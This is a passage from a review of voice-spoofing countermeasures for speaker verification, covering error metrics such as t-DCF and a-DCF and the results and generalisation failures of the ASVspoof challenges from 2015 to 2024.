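Suppose the verifier also accepts 2% of zero-effort impostors, and the countermeasure flags 5% of their speech, the same rate as for customers. These rates give all four error profiles in the TABULA RASA draft standard.

| Impostors | Countermeasure | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | Off | 2% | 2% |
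| Zero-effort | On | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Spoofed | Off | 2% | 40% |
| Spoofed | On | 6.9% | 4% |

The first and last rows differ in the type of impostor as well as the software, so the higher FAR and FRR in the last row do not show that the countermeasure made the system worse. When both tests use spoofed speech, the countermeasure cuts the FAR from 40% to 4%. However, it also raises the FRR from 2% to 6.9%, as the two tests with zero-effort impostors show.

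Evans and colleagues warn against simply discarding the trials that a countermeasure flags. In the invented example, 950 of 1,000 genuine trials would remain, and the verifier would reject 19 of them, for an FRR of 2%. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 would remain and 40 would succeed, for a FAR of 40%. These rates would make the countermeasure seem to have had no effect.

The assumption of independence matters much more for security than for convenience. Without it, the FRR would still be between 5% and 7%, but the FAR under attack could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would reach 10% if every attack that evaded the countermeasure also fooled the verifier, which may happen if the best clones do both well. Still, the results from Alegre and colleagues are roughly what independence would predict. For converted speech, the distance detector reduced the FAR of all five verifiers to about 3% of its previous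 value, and local binary patterns reduced it to about 8%.

Four profiles still don't give a single ranking of countermeasures. The draft standard set each detector to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of genuine speech, and each setting produces different curves. A detector might look best at one setting and worse at another, and the combined result also depends on the verifier. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted a more intuitive metric and perhaps standard verifiers. The field's terminology was also unsettled. The 2014 chapter calls the detector settings FARs, but elsewhere it uses FAR to mean wrongly accepting an impostor.

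One candidate was the expected performance and spoofability curve (EPSC), which researchers demonstrated on face verification. It treats the share of impostors who use spoofing as an explicit variable, $\omega$, and calculates a weighted false acceptance rate:

$$\mathrm{FAR}_\omega = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{FAR}_{\text{zero-effort}} + \omega\,\mathrm{FAR}_{\text{spoof}}.$$

For each value of $\omega$, the researcher chooses a threshold on development data, then plots the error that threshold gives on separate test data. Varying $\omega$ avoids assuming that either none or all of the impostors use spoofed speech. The method can also weight false acceptances and false rejections differently.

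In the invented example, the countermeasure lowers the sum of $\mathrm{FAR}_\omega$ and the FRR only if more than about 13% of impostors use spoofing. That figure assumes fixed thresholds and equal weight for both kinds of error. A bank that considered one fraudulent transfer much worse than one rejected customer would want the countermeasure even if far fewer impostors used spoofing. The curve makes this judgement explicit, but using it still requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

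Wu and colleagues also wanted more research on text-dependent verification and on replay, since researchers had little good data on either. They asked for open-source tools too. Shared code would let other teams reproduce an attack or a detector without guessing its settings, which can change the results considerably. It could also help less skilled attackers, as Evans and colleagues had recognised.

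## Shared evaluations and the survey's influence

The survey's authors began to meet its main demand before it appeared online in October 2014. After calling for standards in 2013, they started work on a common collection of genuine and spoofed speech. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*, date the start to late 2013 in their text and to summer 2014 in a timeline. The collection became the Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing (SAS) corpus, and part of it supplied the data for the first ASVspoof challenge, a competition between spoofing detectors. The challenge ran from December 2014 to March 2015 and was already under way when the survey came out in print.

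Wu, Evans, Kinnunen and Yamagishi worked on both the survey and the first ASVspoof challenge, and the two are better seen as products of one campaign than as cause and effect. The survey's own influence is hard to isolate because anyone who uses ASVspoof data depends on those four people's work, whether or not they have read the survey.

### The four classes after 2015

Researchers used the survey as a reference work. In 2016, Wu and colleagues referred readers to it for countermeasures, though they credited the list of four attacks to the 2013 overview. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, still cite the survey for the basic claim that speaker verification is vulnerable.

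Khan, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, say the survey classified the attacks known at the time well. They also consider it dated and criticize it for seeking a separate countermeasure to each attack instead of one that handles several. They keep all four classes but group them by how the attacks enter the system. Replay and impersonation are "physical access" attacks, which enter through the microphone, while synthesis and conversion are "logical access" attacks, which bypass it.

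Their main addition is the adversarial attack, a small distortion calculated to make a machine-learning system misclassify a recording. It fits poorly into the survey's scheme because an attacker can add the distortion to speech obtained in any of the four ways the survey lists. Khan and colleagues list it both under logical access and as a separate "indirect" attack.

In practice, the challenge organisers have worked with three classes of spoofing. *ASVspoof 2019* calls synthesis, conversion and replay "all three major forms", and none of the five editions of the challenge has tested impersonation.

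### ASVspoof 2015

The first challenge used speech from 106 people, 45 men and 61 women. Specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion contributed ten attacks, seven using voice conversion and three using synthesis. This separated the people making the attacks from those trying to detect them, who had usually been the same. Participants received examples of five attacks, S1 to S5, to develop their detectors. The other five, S6 to S10, appeared only in the final test, which had 9,404 genuine and 184,000 spoofed utterances from 46 speakers who weren't in the development data.

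Sixteen teams each submitted a primary system for ranking. The organisers calculated each system's EER for each attack and then averaged the EERs. The table gives the results for four of the sixteen systems, in percent.

| System and rank | Known attacks, S1–S5 | Unknown attacks, S6–S9 | Unknown attack S10 | All five unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1st | 0.408 | 0.394 | 8.490 | 2.013 |
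| B, 2nd | 0.008 | 0.009 | 19.571 | 3.922 |
| D, 4th | 0.003 | 0.003 | 26.142 | 5.231 |
| P, 16th | 21.206 | 15.763 | 46.102 | 21.831 |

The winner, system A, had an average error rate five times as high on unknown attacks as on known ones. Although this gap resembles the overfitting that the survey had criticized, S10 accounts for all of it. On the other four unknown attacks, the system did slightly better than on the attacks it had been trained on.

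S10, the only one of the ten attacks that didn't use a vocoder, was a unit-selection synthesiser called MaryTTS. S6 to S9 used the same vocoder, STRAIGHT, as four of the five training attacks, so these "unknown" attacks left a trace that every team had already seen. The low error rates on them are therefore weak evidence that detectors could handle new kinds of attack. S10 was the only real test of this, and even the best detector did much worse on it.

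S10 was also the most dangerous of the ten attacks. It needed only free software and 40 sentences from each target speaker, yet it raised the EER of a standard verifier from about 2% to 44% for female voices and 51% for male ones. When the organisers combined all 16 detectors, using weights tuned on the test labels, the EER for detecting S10 was still about 5%.

Detection of S10 soon improved. Wu and colleagues describe a later detector based on constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs), which represent low frequencies in finer detail than usual. It reduced the EER on S10 to about 1.1% and the average over all ten attacks to under 0.3%, although by then researchers already knew which attack was the hardest to detect.

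Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019), in *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*, trained a CQCC detector on the ASVspoof 2015 data. Its average EER was 0.44% on that database's test set and 35% on BTAS 2016, a database of attacks played through loudspeakers. Much of the increase came from plain replay, which the training data didn't contain and which the detector missed nearly half the time. The EER was still 18% on synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker.

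The 2015 challenge did not follow several of the survey's recommendations. It included no replay or impersonation attacks, and all the genuine speech was recorded in one quiet chamber, with no telephone channels. It also tested detectors without a verifier. In a newsletter that November, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) wrote that they did this mainly for simplicity, and so that teams without experience in speaker verification could take part.

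The metric was also lenient. Averaging a separate EER for each attack in effect gives the detector a different threshold for each one, set using the correct labels. With a single threshold for all attacks, the EERs were on average 65% higher in relative terms.

### Replay and the tandem cost

The organisers devoted the 2017 edition to replay. In 2019 they covered synthesis, conversion and replay, and adopted a measure that scores the detector and the verifier together, the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF). The organisers supply a verifier with a fixed threshold, and each team supplies a detector. In simplified form,

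$$\text{t-DCF}(\tau) = \frac{C_0 + C_1\,P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + C_2\,P_{\text{fa}}(\tau)}{C_0 + \min(C_1, C_2)},$$

where $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects at threshold $\tau$, and $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the share of spoofed speech that it accepts. $C_0$ is the cost of the verifier's own errors on human speech, which would remain even with a perfect detector. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the detector's two errors. They depend on how common attacks are and how harmful each error is, and $C_2$ also depends on how often spoofed speech fools the verifier. A detector thus loses little by missing an attack that the verifier would have rejected anyway. A score of 1 means that the detector is no better than accepting everything or rejecting everything.

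The verifier in the previous section's invented system rejects 2% of customers and accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 40% of attacks. If 5% of calls are attacks, about 1% come from ordinary impostors, and accepting either costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer, the expected cost per call is about 0.22 without a detector. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine speech and 90% of attacks lowers it to about 0.087, for a t-DCF of 0.39. A perfect detector would have a t-DCF of about 0.09.

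In the 2019 contest for detecting synthetic and converted speech, the best entry combined seven detectors. It had an EER of 0.22% and a t-DCF of 0.069, when a perfect detector would have scored 0.063. The organisers identified one voice converter, A17, as the worst case because the same entry's t-DCF on it was 0.44, over six times higher. However, even a perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on A17. The verifier's errors on human speech are the same whatever the attack, so this high minimum means that A17, though hard to detect, seldom fooled the verifier. Detectors therefore had little harm to prevent, and A17 wasn't the most serious threat to a bank.

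### Detectors that learned the database

The replay contest in 2019 used simulated rooms and loudspeakers, which let the organisers control the conditions precisely. They also included some real replay recordings that didn't count towards the ranking. The best single detector had an EER of 0.52% on simulated replay and 19.68% on real replay. The EER of one of the organisers' simple baseline detectors rose only from 11.04% to 12.73%, and it beat all the leading entries on real recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* attributes the gap mostly to background noise, which the simulation lacked. The leading teams had evidently fitted their detectors to the simulation as well as to replay.

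Detectors can also use the silence around an utterance as a shortcut, as in the 2017 replay database. Researchers sometimes left it in on purpose, as Paul and colleagues did because non-speech frames might help with detection. If the silence differs between genuine and spoofed speech only because of how someone prepared the files, a detector that relies on it will fail on other data.

For the fifth edition, the organisers cut the silence and other non-speech sounds from the start and end of every test utterance, which removes one shortcut detectors could use, according to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), their first report on the results. They also replaced the genuine speech of the earlier databases, which came from about 100 speakers recorded in a studio, with audiobook readings by almost 2,000 volunteers, each with their own microphone and room.

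### ASVspoof 5

According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), ASVspoof 2021 had separate tracks for logical access, physical access and deepfake speech, which is meant to deceive people and need not involve a speaker verification system. The 2021 edition also added the effects of transmission and compression. ASVspoof 5 followed in 2024, and *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (June 2026) still described it as the latest edition.

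Attackers were better prepared in ASVspoof 5 than in earlier evaluations, because the people who contributed attacks for the final test could try them against stand-in detectors and adjust their software before submitting it. This partly answers the objection that a fixed database can't represent an attacker who adapts, although the contributors adapted to the organisers' detectors, not the participants'. None of the 16 attacks in the final test appeared in the training data, and seven were adversarial. The organisers made these seven by passing synthetic or converted speech through one or both of two filters, Malafide, which targets detectors, and Malacopula, which targets speaker verifiers.

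Fifty-three teams took part. They could train only on the data provided in the closed condition, but in the open condition they could also use foundation models, which are large neural networks that other researchers had trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. The lowest EER for detection alone was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. The organisers' two baselines, which had been competitive on earlier databases, had much higher EERs of 29% and 36%.

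The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was MaryTTS, which detectors had also failed to catch in 2015. Detectors did better against some of the newest systems, which can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. In the open condition, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect, and YourTTS, a modern voice cloner, was the hardest. Foundation models therefore seem to have solved the problem of detecting MaryTTS, but this took about ten years, and training on newer synthesisers alone had not been enough.

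Detectors did worst on recordings that had passed through Encodec, a neural network that compresses audio. In 2016 Wu and colleagues had warned that telephone codecs work much like vocoders, the components that generate synthetic speech, so a detector might reject genuine callers. Neural codecs make this problem worse because they leave traces on real speech that resemble a vocoder's. Some participants asked what should count as "spoofed". The organisers had defined it as speech made with synthesis or conversion, and Wang and colleagues accept that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of this.

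The organisers also stopped ranking detectors by EER. They assumed that 5% of speech is spoofed and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording, which gives the cost

$$\text{DCF}(\tau) = 1.90\,P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + P_{\text{fa}}(\tau).$$

They ranked teams by this cost at the best possible threshold, but also calculated it at a threshold fixed in advance. The winner in the open condition had a cost of 0.075 at the best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one. The fixed threshold was about −0.64, and the winning detector's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it accepted every fake. The third-placed team had converted its scores to the expected scale, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138. A simple formula largely corrects the winner's scores, so the fault was in their scale and not in the detector's ability to tell real speech from fake.

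A second contest covered verification and detection together. The t-DCF requires separate scores from the two programs, so the organisers adopted a version that also works for a single combined program, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF):

$$\text{a-DCF} \approx 1.58\,P_{\text{miss}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{fa, impostor}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{fa, spoof}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine customers rejected, and the other two terms are the shares of zero-effort impostors and spoofing attacks accepted. The organisers' verifier scored 0.69 with no detector and 0.68 with one of the baseline detectors. The best entries scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one. The leading teams concentrated on detection, combining up to 12 detectors with one or two verifiers.

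The fifth edition had no contest for replay, the easiest attack to carry out. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* also notes that the methods for making the attacks were partly undisclosed, which complicates reproduction. This is hard to avoid completely, because organisers can't publish an attack in advance and still use it as an unknown one. The 2015 survey had asked for both open tools and attacks that developers hadn't seen.

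### Testing the winners on other recordings

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams in the open condition to run their detectors, without retraining, on other databases. Four teams, not including the winner, agreed. Each test used about 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake utterances. The "In the Wild" database contains real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, collected from social networks and video platforms. The figures are EERs in percent.

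| Test data | T36 (2nd) | T27 (3rd) | T23 (4th) | T43 (5th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In the Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

On databases other than ASVspoof 5, every result but one is above 10%. The detectors in the second row use foundation models and had trained on far more advanced fakes, yet they got at least 10% on attacks from 2015. By 2016, researchers had reported an average EER of under 0.3% on those attacks with an older detector. It had trained on data from the same database, which evidently mattered more than a decade of better technology.

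The rankings didn't carry over either. T43 came last of the four on ASVspoof 5 by the official measure, but first on the celebrity recordings. It was by far the worst on the 2019 and 2021 logical-access data. A buyer who used the challenge results to choose between these four products could easily pick the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then took one detector based on a foundation model and trained it on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets. They tested each version on 14 collections. The EER fell as low as 2.0% on In the Wild, so real-world recordings aren't always harder than laboratory ones, but no version got below 21.7% on Codecfake. The best EER over all the pooled data was 12.7%, from the version trained on ASVspoof 2015 and ASVspoof 5. More varied training data helps, though no combination gave acceptable results on every collection. Wang and colleagues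 conclude that current detectors overfit to the recording conditions and synthesis methods of particular databases.

They would like future editions to have more languages, speakers and recording conditions, especially in the test data, since every ASVspoof challenge so far has used only English. They also see a reason to use genuine training recordings made in similar conditions, because a detector trained on them is more likely to learn the marks of spoofing than some accidental difference between microphones.

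*RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a contest separate from ASVspoof, with over 100,000 test utterances in four languages, altered in the ways recordings change when people share them through the media. Participants knew the number of languages, but not that the recordings also included regional dialects. The contest ranks detectors by EER, which the ASVspoof organisers had just abandoned as their main measure, so its rankings won't show whether a detector works at a threshold chosen in advance.
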